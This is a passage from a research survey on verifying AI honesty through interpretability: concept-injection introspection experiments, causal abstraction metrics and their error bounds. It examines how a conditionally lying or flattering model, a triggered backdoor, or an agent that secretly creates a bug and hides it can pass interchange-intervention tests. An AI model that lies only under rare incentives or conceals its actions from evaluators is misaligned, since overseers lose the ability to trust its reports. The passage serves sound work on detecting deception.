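Intention also has a behavioural test. Roughly, $S$ intends an outcome if $S$ would be willing to do something else once that outcome was guaranteed.

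In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. The opponent then doesn't attack, just as if the signaller were strong. If the opponent had been certain not to attack, the weak signaller would have retreated and got 3. It defended to prevent the attack, which counts as deception.

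One advantage of the definition is that it doesn't require access to activations, so outsiders could apply it to a model they can only talk to. It also takes the listener into account, which the four conditions don't. A model that reports the opposite of $B$ to a user who never believes the report fails incentive independence or dependence, but it doesn't deceive the user.

However, under a behavioural definition of belief, the weak signaller in this game has no belief about its own strength. It has observed that it's weak, but it defends either way, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the observation. This is a problem for AI honesty, because people most want to ask "did it know?" about a model that tells every user the test passed. Someone with access to activations could look for a state that distinguishes failed tests from passed ones even though the report doesn't depend on it. A behavioural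 definition also can't distinguish $R = B$ from $R = E$, since the two agree on all inputs.

Applying the definition requires knowing what an agent would have done in other circumstances. Sahbane and colleagues check this by going through every possible setting of each game. When they used the check during training to block deceptive policies, the agents learned the best honest policy in both games. They warn that the check might become intractable in larger problems, and a conversation with a language model is much larger than either game.

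### Honest, truthful and right about the reasons

A report is truthful if $R = X$ and honest if $R = B$. The two properties differ whenever $B$ is wrong. A sincere error is honest but false, and a conditional liar with a mistaken belief can tell the truth by accident. Checking reports against test results therefore measures truthfulness, and is evidence about honesty only to the extent that $B$ tends to be right.

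A faithful explanation is different again, because it concerns what influenced $B$. If a coding model says "I concluded that it passed because of the last line of the log", an experimenter can check this by changing the last line and seeing whether $B$ changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models can fail to describe accurately the internal mechanisms they use for calculations. A model that misdescribes how it reached an answer may still give the correct answer sincerely.

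Honesty about the world doesn't require a model to examine itself either. Philosophers have suggested that people answer "Do I believe it's raining?" by thinking about the weather, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions in a survey of theories of introspection. Likewise, a coding model can answer "Did the test pass?" honestly if its answer depends on $B$, without having another state about $B$. Most experiments on the link from internal states to reports set a harder task, because they ask the model about its own states.

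### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state did, which is close to the dependence condition above. The state must influence the description inside the network, not through the model reading its own output. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state itself.

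He tested Claude models by concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded activations just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, injected the vector, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to notice an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly.

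Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested and now more than a year old, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". So some of its reports depend on an internal state, though it fails on most trials.

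Another experiment in the same paper is closer to everyday honesty. Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that it was an accident. But when he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no comparable effect. The model's answer about its own intention therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, as it should. But in the same reply, the model also made up a reason for having thought of bread.

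These experiments inject concepts rather than propositions. Testing whether a model faithfully reports a proposition such as "the test passed" would require a representation of the whole statement, and Lindsey leaves open whether his method would work with those. He also used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and injection puts the models in a state they never encounter in training.

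### What the replications found

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They separated noticing an injection from naming it. The figures below are for the best layer in each case and leave out garbled and off-topic answers:

| | Notices an injection | Names the right concept |
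|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection on the 30 to 50 trials without one. Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". If the models had partial access to the content of the injection, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. They think the correct guesses come from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept. Consistent with this, the models named the concept correctly much less often when the injection stopped before they began to answer.

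Their controls also showed that an injection can easily produce false claims. At one of the settings where the main effect was most convincing, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported its own injection, so the effect isn't only a bias towards "yes". But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

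Prompts make a large difference too. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection to the prompt cut a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped Qwen models.

Singh and colleagues add an objection that applies to the six-variable model. They argue that a test of introspection needs *privileged access*, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. This requirement distinguishes $R = B$ from $R = E$. They found that some published tests don't meet it. In one, researchers measured how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a contradicting claim in the prompt, sorted the results into three categories, and asked the model to predict the category from examples. In one version of the task, Llama 3 70B got 46% right, while a simple classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and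 "Rome", got 50%. The model may have been reporting on its internal conflict, but it could also have done this well by learning which names go with which category.

Concept injection tests privileged access, because the text stays the same while the activations change. But it leaves unclear what the report depends on, because "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" were true in the same trials in Lindsey's experiments. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the same test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, since outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

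Singh and colleagues also require the report to come from a state that is *about* another state, which is a reasonable demand on claims of self-awareness. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become too large would detect many injections, but few people would call it introspection. For honesty about $X$, the finding about content is more damaging. If overwriting "passed" with "failed" made a coding model say only that something seemed off, its report would depend on the state but still fail the dependence condition, because the user wouldn't learn that the test had failed.

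### Which states reach the report

Recent work on Claude models gives a more detailed picture of the states that affect reports. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they compute the average effect of a small change in the activations there on the activations in the final layer, at the same or a later position in the text:

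$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's step from final activations to words gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. The direction for "rugby" makes the model, on average, more likely to say "rugby" now or later.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for an item outside its ten most likely answers. The new item became one of its five most likely answers on 88% of trials. This isn't surprising given how they chose the directions, but a comparison with ordinary concept vectors is more informative. They split each concept vector into a part that combines a few word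 directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded on 59% of trials, although it accounts for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, while swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded on 5%.

A probe trained to find $B$ may pick out a direction that reads the concept best but consists mostly of activity that hardly affects what the model says about it. An experimenter who edits only that activity could wrongly conclude that the report doesn't depend on the state at all.

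The word directions also affect more than which word the model names. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as predicted on 70% of 50 such prompts. So a state that a model can report also takes part in its reasoning, which is some evidence for shared use.

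Another experiment shows a limit to this sharing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations over the accompanying question. When asked for the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. And when asked whether a Spanish passage with an inserted French sentence switched languages, it answered "yes" with or without the swap. They tested only eight passages, but the contrast between the first two tasks and the last two was nearly complete.

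After this swap, the model reports one thing and does another, much like the model with separate states. Nobody would call it deceptive, because its report and its writing agree in unedited runs. Still, the experiment shows that a model can use one state when asked to name the language or reason from it, and another when it writes. A swap can change several kinds of answer without changing routine behaviour. An experiment on shared use in a coding model should therefore measure habitual actions, such as the next command it runs, as well as answers to further questions about the test.

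The method finds directions for single words, which limits its use for propositions. A list containing "test" and "passed" doesn't show which test passed, or whether it is the model or the user who believes it passed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may bind concepts together in ways that such a list can't capture.

They also found states that affect honesty without standing for $X$. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked for them. They then had it summarise the work in 27 transcripts in which an agent failed to find a bug and secretly created one, without asking it to reflect. On a scale from 0 for open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing the directions for 176 words such as "honest" and "ethical" raised it to 0.22. These directions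 don't represent whether the bug is real, but they seem to affect whether the model discloses what it has done. The six-variable model has no variable for that, so an analyst who studied only $B$ and $I$ would miss them.

### Training a network to fit the model

If a network doesn't satisfy $R = B$, researchers can train it until it does. *Interchange intervention training*, which Geiger and coworkers introduced in 2021, uses the same swaps as DAS but trains the network instead of searching it. The researcher chooses which activations will stand for the variable, then adjusts the weights until each swap gives the output the high-level model predicts. For the coding model, this would mean choosing some activations to be $B$ and training the network to answer "failed" whenever those activations are swapped in from a run with a failed test.

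Even if it succeeds, training on reports alone only teaches the network to base its *reports* on the chosen activations. If its decisions about repairing code rely on other activations, the training will have created a model with separate states. To prevent this, the training would have to include swaps that predict $A$ as well as $R$, and swaps with $I = 1$.

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, use this kind of training to explain a classifier in words. Their classifiers take an image with some text and decide, for instance, whether a meme is offensive. The classifier stays frozen. A small language model, GPT-2, receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and writes an explanation. A copy of the classifier's final part then has to reach the same decision from GPT-2's output. The training minimises a sum of four terms:

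$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}$$

The first term rewards explanations that resemble human-written ones. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ penalises differences between the decisions of the original and the copy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}$ penalises differences between their weights. For the interchange term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$, the researchers swap the same random 20% of neurons in both the original and the copy at each step and penalise any difference in the resulting decisions. They prove that, under their assumptions, the whole explainer becomes a causal abstraction of the classifier, and report that it beats other methods on their own measure of faithfulness.

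It's less clear that this guarantee covers the sentence a user reads. The copy receives GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the length of the explanation, rather than the sentence itself. Those scores can carry a lot of information about the classifier's state without changing which words GPT-2 picks. GPT-2 learned its wording from explanations that people wrote for the correct answers, because nobody has a record of the classifier's actual reasons. An explanation could therefore give a sensible human reason for calling a meme offensive while the scores behind it carry the classifier's actual reason, which may be quite different. To close this gap, the researchers would have to make the copy decide from the words alone, then check that changing the stated reason changes the decision in the way the reason implies.

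## What an approximate match leaves open

The best description of how Alpaca compares prices had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90, so about one swap in ten gave an answer that the description didn't predict. Under the exact definition of causal abstraction, a single failure refutes the description. Few trained networks could meet that standard, so researchers have also defined **approximate abstraction**, which allows a measured amount of error. This complicates claims about honesty, because the same small error could come from occasional mistakes or from a lie that the model tells only when lying benefits it.

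### Measuring the error

Exact abstraction requires that intervening and then translating give the same state as translating and then intervening. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, let the two states differ and measure how far apart they are. Their running example is an earlier model of El Niño, which summarised maps of Pacific winds and sea temperatures as two variables and predicted the effect of wind on temperature only roughly.

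The definition starts from a distance $d$ between states of the high-level model and takes the largest distance over all allowed interventions $i$ and inputs $u$:

$$d_\tau(\mathcal{L}, \mathcal{H}) = \max_{i,\,u}\ d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i, u)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}, u')\big)$$

Here $u'$ is the high-level counterpart of $u$, and Beckers and colleagues choose the pairing of inputs that makes the result smallest. If that smallest result is at most $\alpha$, then $\mathcal{H}$ is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$. When $\alpha = 0$, the abstraction is exact.

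The analyst has to choose $d$. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice open because it depends on what the model is for. A researcher who cares about predictions of height but not of gender can give gender a weight of zero, and another researcher can do the opposite. In the coding example, an analyst could compare only the reports, or also check whether the model goes back to repair the code. The analyst could also count a false "passed" as worse than a false "failed".

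This definition uses only the worst case, so how often each input occurs doesn't affect the result. Beckers and colleagues also give versions that use probabilities. One averages the distance over inputs and then takes the worst intervention. Another uses the probability that the distance reaches some threshold, which suits people who worry about serious errors but not small ones. A third also averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention, since many patterns of activations may count as $B \leftarrow 0$.

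*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) summarises a more general way to measure an approximate match, using a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the results into one number. IIA is the special case where the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, the distribution is given by the base–source pairs the researcher chooses to test, and the statistic is the mean.

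Two invented networks show how much these choices matter. Both should report $B$ after a swap. The distance is the gap between the probability a network gives to "passed" and the value, 0 or 1, that $R = B$ predicts. One network always gives the right answer a probability of 0.97. The other gives it a probability of 1 in 97% of cases and 0 in the remaining 3%.

| | Hedging network | Network with rare failures |
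|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Worst distance | 0.03 | 1 |
| Chance of a distance of 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.03 |
| IIA, using the more probable answer | 100% | 97% |

Someone who saw only the average distance would think that the two networks were equally reliable.

Beckers and colleagues reasonably offer averages, since people often use an abstraction precisely to ignore rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, covers only gases in equilibrium. When we set a room to 70°F, we can ignore the possibility of superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average, because we know the heater has a fan that circulates the air. A claim about a model's honesty may have no similar justification for ignoring rare cases. If a model lies only when lying is rewarded, and such situations are uncommon, its lies are rare cases, but they are the ones users most need to know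 about.

### A liar that scores 99%

The conditional liar reports $B$ unless there is an incentive, and then it reports the opposite. Suppose that $B$ is a fair coin flip and that an incentive is present in a share $p$ of the base inputs, independently of $B$. An analyst tests the hypothesis $R = B$ with swaps. Each swap sets $B$ to its value on the source input. If the base has no incentive, the network reports this value, as the hypothesis predicts. If the base has an incentive, it reports the opposite. The score is therefore

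$$\mathrm{IIA} = (1 - p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot 0 = 1 - p.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the honest description has an IIA of 99%, well above the best score in the Alpaca experiment. The correct description, which includes the incentive, would score 100%, only one percentage point higher.

A network whose report does not depend on the swapped state scores 50%, because half of the swaps leave $B$ unchanged. Testing only pairs in which $B$ differs would lower this score to 0%, but the lying network would still score 99%, since its failure rate is the same on those pairs.

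A flatterer, which always answers "passed" when there is an incentive, is arguably more realistic, and the honest description fits it even better. The flatterer's answer agrees with $R = B$ whenever the source has a passing test, so the description scores $1 - p/2$, or 99.5%.

These scores also depend on the mix of inputs. On a test set without incentives, the conditional liar scores 100%. If half of the inputs contain an incentive, it scores 50%, the same as a network that ignores $B$, even though $B$ and the incentive together determine everything it reports. An IIA therefore means little without an account of how the researchers chose the inputs. Separate scores of 100% without an incentive and 0% with one would be much more informative here, but to calculate them, the analyst must already suspect that incentives matter.

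In theory, a worst-case measure doesn't need this suspicion. If the distance is 1 for a wrong report and 0 for a right one, the liar is at distance 1 from the honest description for any $p$ above zero. But a network that misreports only one garbled log in a billion is also at distance 1. The worst case is also hard to estimate. A random sample of swaps gives the average with a known margin of error, but gives only a lower bound on the worst-case distance. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) choose an average for their own measure because it is easier to estimate by sampling.

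A perfect score on a sample also leaves room for rare lies. Suppose researchers test 3,000 random swaps and none fails. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of this result is $(1 - q)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 0.1%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on this distribution is at most about 0.1%. But if the liar's trigger occurs in one input in a million, the chance that the sample contains it even once is

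$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

It would take about three million swaps to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

Méloux and colleagues measured this relationship on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They built the networks with Tracr, which converts a program into network weights, so they knew exactly how each one worked. Each network ranked the numbers in a list. They tested a wrong description, which gave the first number the highest rank instead of the lowest whenever it was the smallest in the list. The description is therefore wrong for one in $\ell$ lists of $\ell$ different numbers. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, the number of interventions needed to expose the error grew in proportion to $\ell$. They conclude that the number needed depends on how rare the error is and not on the network's depth or width.

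That's encouraging for tests on large models, but it applies only to triggers that the test distribution contains. For example, the code-writing models with the 2024 trigger have $p = 0$ on a test set from 2023, and so does a model that lies only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. The 0.1% bound could be correct for the test set without applying to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### An error or a wrong description

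Suppose 30 of the 3,000 swaps fail, all of them with an incentive in the base. The network may have made errors, or $R = B$ may be the wrong description of it. The swap may also not have properly changed the belief, perhaps because the network holds a second copy and relies on that copy when there is an incentive.

The individual answers help separate these possibilities. The table shows what different networks report when the base contains an incentive. In the last column, the network is honest, but the swap has no effect, so the report still follows the base.

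| $B$ in base | $B$ in source | Prediction of $R = B$ | Conditional liar | Flatterer | Swap has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | "passed" | "failed" | "passed" | "passed" |
| 1 | 0 | "failed" | "passed" | "passed" | "passed" |
| 0 | 1 | "passed" | "failed" | "passed" | "failed" |
| 0 | 0 | "failed" | "passed" | "passed" | "failed" |

The flatterer and the ineffective swap both agree with the prediction in two of four rows, so they have the same IIA. They differ when the base has a failed test. Researchers who publish only the IIA leave out this difference.

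Even with the full list of answers, a more complicated description always fits. "$R = B$ unless there is an incentive" accounts for every failure of the conditional liar. If the failures had been scattered, "$R = B$ except on these 30 pairs" would have accounted for them too.

The analyst can also do the opposite, keeping the simple description and attributing the mismatch to the network. Beckers and colleagues prove that if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, then for any approximate abstraction there is a modified low-level model, with the same variables but different rules, that the high-level model describes exactly. This is a legitimate way to reason, and physicists use it when they explain the ideal gas law by imagining particles that collide without friction and then summarising their energy as temperature. But the theorem puts no limit on how far the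 modified rules may be from the real ones, so a network that misreports what it represents can always be described as an honest network that malfunctions.

Geiger and colleagues faced the same problem with misrepresentation, a concept that seems to make sense only if we can prefer a less accurate description to a more accurate one. They gave simplicity, prediction and correction by a larger system as possible reasons for that preference. We can apply each reason to two descriptions of the coding model, "honest with lapses" and "dishonest under condition $C$".

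A preference for short descriptions favours "honest with lapses" over "dishonest when $C$ holds" only when very few swaps fail. In the experiment, 30 of 3,000 swaps failed. "Honest with lapses" doesn't specify which ones, so reproducing the results also requires a list of the failures, which takes about 240 bits (yes-or-no choices). Picking $C$ from a million candidate conditions takes only about 20 bits, so the dishonest description is much shorter if $C$ holds in exactly the cases that failed. With two failures, the list takes about 22 bits and the two descriptions are nearly the same length. With one failure, the list takes about 12 bits and "honest with lapses" is shorter. A rare trigger is also easiest to miss when there are so few failures.

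Researchers can test the two descriptions on new inputs, where they imply different failure rates. If the lapses are random, about 1% of new swaps should fail whether or not $C$ holds. If the model is dishonest under $C$, every swap with $C$ in the base should fail. Five new swaps with $C$ would be enough to decide, because the chance of five random lapses in a row is $0.01^5$, or one in ten billion. This is probably the best of the tests, and it takes little work once somebody has thought of $C$, which is the hard part.

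The descriptions also differ in how useful they are after more training, which could change how often $C$ leads to a false report. A count of past lapses is no guide to whether this has happened, but an analyst who knows $C$ can repeat the test on each new version.

The people who train and use a model determine whether the larger system around it treats false reports as errors. If users complain about false reports and developers train against them, we have some basis for calling the reports lapses from a standard of honesty. If developers reward finished work and rarely check it, training may strengthen the false reports instead. The model's own corrections are weaker evidence of such a standard. For example, the Claude models' confessions about leaked answers are consistent with an earlier oversight, but also with a model that doesn't volunteer awkward facts.

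The content of $C$ matters as well. "The log is longer than 50,000 words" and "the user is hoping for a pass" could be equally short and predict equally many failures. A model that fails under the first condition is probably struggling with long inputs, and one that fails under the second looks dishonest. Under causal abstraction, both descriptions are equally good. To call one of the models dishonest, the analyst needs a separate judgment about which conditions count as incentives.

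### Other ways to grade a match

An average doesn't show where the failures occur, so some researchers have looked for the inputs on which a description holds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) did this for networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers treated 1,000 examples as points in a graph, joined two examples if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and searched for the largest group in which every pair was joined. For the conditional liar with $p = 0.01$, this group would contain the roughly 990 examples without an incentive, and an analyst could examine the ten or so left over. However, the researchers considered only examples that the network had answered correctly. This is reasonable when studying how a network solves a task, but it would invalidate a study of honesty. If $B$ is accurate, the conditional liar gives wrong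 answers on exactly the examples with an incentive, so the filter would remove all of them and the honest description would appear to hold without exception.

Pîslar and colleagues let the description vary with the input. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and used DAS at each of its 12 layers to look for the separate numbers, the sums of two numbers and the full sum. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. In the layers between, every description except the full sum was only partly accurate, and they infer from this that the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

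Pîslar and colleagues address this by combining several small causal models and assigning each input to one of them. Some inputs go to a model with no intermediate variables, which doesn't describe how the network reaches its answer. The combination's *faithfulness* is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and its *strength* is the number of inputs it assigns to models that do have intermediate variables. Strength trades off against faithfulness because a stronger description has more chances to be wrong. In experiments with GPT-2 Small on arithmetic and logic, combined models were stronger than single ones at every level of faithfulness.

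For the conditional liar, a combined model could apply $R = B$ to the 99% of inputs without an incentive and leave the rest uncovered. It would then have perfect faithfulness and 99% coverage. This is more useful than an average of 99%, because a reviewer can see which inputs the claim of honesty doesn't cover. Anyone who relies on the result needs both figures, since a description can be perfectly faithful and still uninformative. In the addition experiment, the description with only the full sum scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the network hadn't yet added anything. The 256 directions that DAS used could carry everything in the inputs that affected the answer. A belief variable defined as "whatever determines what the model will say" could get a perfect score in the same way.

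In **causal scrubbing**, which Chan and coworkers proposed in 2022, the experimenter replaces a network's activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and then measures whether the network still performs as well. If $R = B$ is right, the experimenter should be able to replace everything except $B$ without hurting performance. Geiger and colleagues equate this kind of replacement with an interchange intervention.

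The result again depends on the scoring. Suppose the experimenter keeps the liar's $B$, which is always accurate, and takes everything else from a random conversation, including any state that represents an incentive. The liar now lies whenever the random conversation contained an incentive, which happens with probability $p = 0.01$. Its accuracy is 99% both before and after the replacement, because the replacement only moves the lies to different inputs. An experimenter who compares average performance would see no change and accept the honest description. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal the problem, since $2p(1 - p)$, or about 2%, of them would differ.

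Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems for which the right high-level description is well established, ranging from a gas of particles to the transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. They also created wrong descriptions and checked whether each measure could distinguish them from the right ones. Measures based on outputs or on the information in internal states were unreliable, while those based on causal abstraction did best overall.

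They then designed six harder experiments, in which the flaw either did not affect ordinary behaviour or showed up only under particular interventions. IIA distinguished the right description from the wrong one in only two of the six. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA compares only outputs, so even with a perfect score, the description and the system can disagree about the variables in between. Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, distinguished the two descriptions in all six experiments. It averages the error over interventions that often set several variables at once. It also overwrites the parts of the system that the description leaves out, which shouldn't change anything if those parts are irrelevant. Without this overwriting, the measure missed two of the six flaws, including a hidden common cause.

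The coin-flip example needs the extra step because $R = B$ leaves out the incentive. If the experimenter sets the incentive at random, it is present in half of the trials instead of 1%, and the experimenter soon catches the liar. Without the step, the liar's average error would be 0.01. Méloux and colleagues count a description as correct if its error is at most 0.10, so the liar would pass as honest by that standard.

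It's unclear how well overwriting the left-out parts would work on a language model. Only two of the ten benchmark systems had any such parts, so most of the evidence for this step comes from the purpose-built experiments. In one of those, overwriting also made the correct description look worse, because it sometimes pushed the system into states it never normally reaches. In a coding model, a description with a handful of variables leaves out nearly the whole network. Random noise in all those activations would be more likely to break the model than to make it act as if the user were hopeful. The experimenter could instead copy activations from real conversations, but incentives would then appear only as often as they do in those conversations, so someone would still have to think of the incentive and collect conversations that contain it.

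## Several descriptions can pass the same tests

Even when a description passes every test perfectly, another description may pass them just as well. The two may describe different algorithms, so two analysts can disagree about what the network computes. Or they may describe the same algorithm but locate it in different places, so the analysts agree about the computation but identify different activations as the belief variable. Both happen in networks small enough to check completely.

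### Every explanation of a small network

The logical function XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for computing it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The two algorithms give the same output for all four input pairs, but their intermediate steps differ. On (1, 1), both checks succeed in the first algorithm and both fail in the second.

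In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on functions like this one and went through all the candidates rather than looking for a single good explanation. They first looked for circuits, the parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations. In a network that computed XOR, a function with four possible inputs, 85 circuits got every answer right. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 complete explanations in total.

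They also worked in the other direction, as causal abstraction does, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that behaved under intervention as each algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect mappings that were also minimal, meaning they included no unnecessary neurons. At least one of the two algorithms must therefore fit the network in 80 or more ways.

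Some of this variety is probably trivial. If a neuron is active only when both inputs are 1, an analyst can read high activity as "both" or low activity as "not both", and adjust the next step to match. But fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Larger networks had more explanations, as one would expect, since each extra connection doubles the number of possible subnetworks. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer, perhaps because neurons used for several functions are more constrained in how they compute each one.

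These numbers are hard to extrapolate to a language model. XOR has four inputs, so there are only 16 base–source pairs on which a swap could distinguish two explanations. A language model has vastly more inputs and activations. The additional inputs should eliminate many candidate explanations, but the additional activations should add many.

### Many places in a language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers have found some that differ greatly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) returns to the task of completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. It reports two subnetworks that both do this perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

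*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) checked small groups of neurons exhaustively. The models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and overwrote them with their values from the easier question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") on 28 of 32 questions. Overwriting twelve random neurons never had this effect.

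Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. The full group was rarely necessary, and the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

This could happen even if the model stored the answer only once, in a representation spread across neurons. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so each half of the representation may have been enough to change the output. Consistent with this, separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 when it was surer), though Yavuz chose the cut-off between the two groups after seeing some of the results. If a coding model is undecided between "passed" and "failed", an experimenter may be able to change its report by intervening in many places,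 none of which need be where it stores the test result.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can look important without carrying the relevant information. Setting twelve neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and the effect held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held information specific to Paris. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found something similar across six tasks and five models. Disabling the attention heads and MLP blocks identified for one task hurt performance on that task about as much as disabling those identified for another.

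*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that tests which change one thing at a time can miss causes when several are each sufficient to produce the effect. An analyst who tests each one in turn could conclude that none of them matters.

### Two inputs that always agree

An analyst also has to choose which inputs to test, and an unlucky choice can let a wrong description pass perfectly. In one puzzle about causal abstraction, a system has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A middle variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_4$ copies $X_3$. $X_2$ has no effect on the output.

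Someone proposes a high-level model in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$, with the mapping

$$Y_1 = X_2, \qquad Y_2 = X_3, \qquad Y_3 = X_4.$$

The high-level model is wrong because it traces the output to $X_2$. But if the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two models agree both without interventions and under interventions on the middle variable. On the input (0, 0), for instance, setting $X_3$ to 1 changes the output to 1, and setting $Y_2$ to 1 does the same in the high-level model. The wrong model therefore counts as a valid abstraction, even though it predicts an output of 0 on the input (1, 0), where the true output is 1.

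The high-level model identifies the wrong cause even on the two inputs where its predictions are right, so adding the condition "only when $X_1 = X_2$" wouldn't fix it. More generally, no test can guarantee how a network behaves on untested inputs, since for any set of inputs we can build a second network that matches the first on all of them and differs on a new one. But the mistake about the cause is easier to avoid, because the analyst has the network and can see that $X_3$ reads $X_1$, or can set $X_2$ alone to 1 and see that the output doesn't change.

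To apply the puzzle to honesty, let $X_2$ be the truth about whether the test passed and $X_1$ be what a human reviewer would believe about it. The network reports what the reviewer would believe, as the human simulator does, but the analyst proposes that it reports the truth.

| Did the test pass? | What would the reviewer believe? | Network's report | Honest description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
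| Yes | It passed | "passed" | "passed" |
| No | It failed | "failed" | "failed" |
| No | It passed | "passed" | "failed" |
| Yes | It failed | "failed" | "passed" |

If the tests contain only the first two kinds of case, the honest description scores 100%, with or without swaps. A swap copies the middle state from the source conversation, so the network reports what the source's reviewer would believe, and the analyst expects it to report the source's true result. If a share $d$ of the source conversations are of the last two kinds, then

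$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - d.$$

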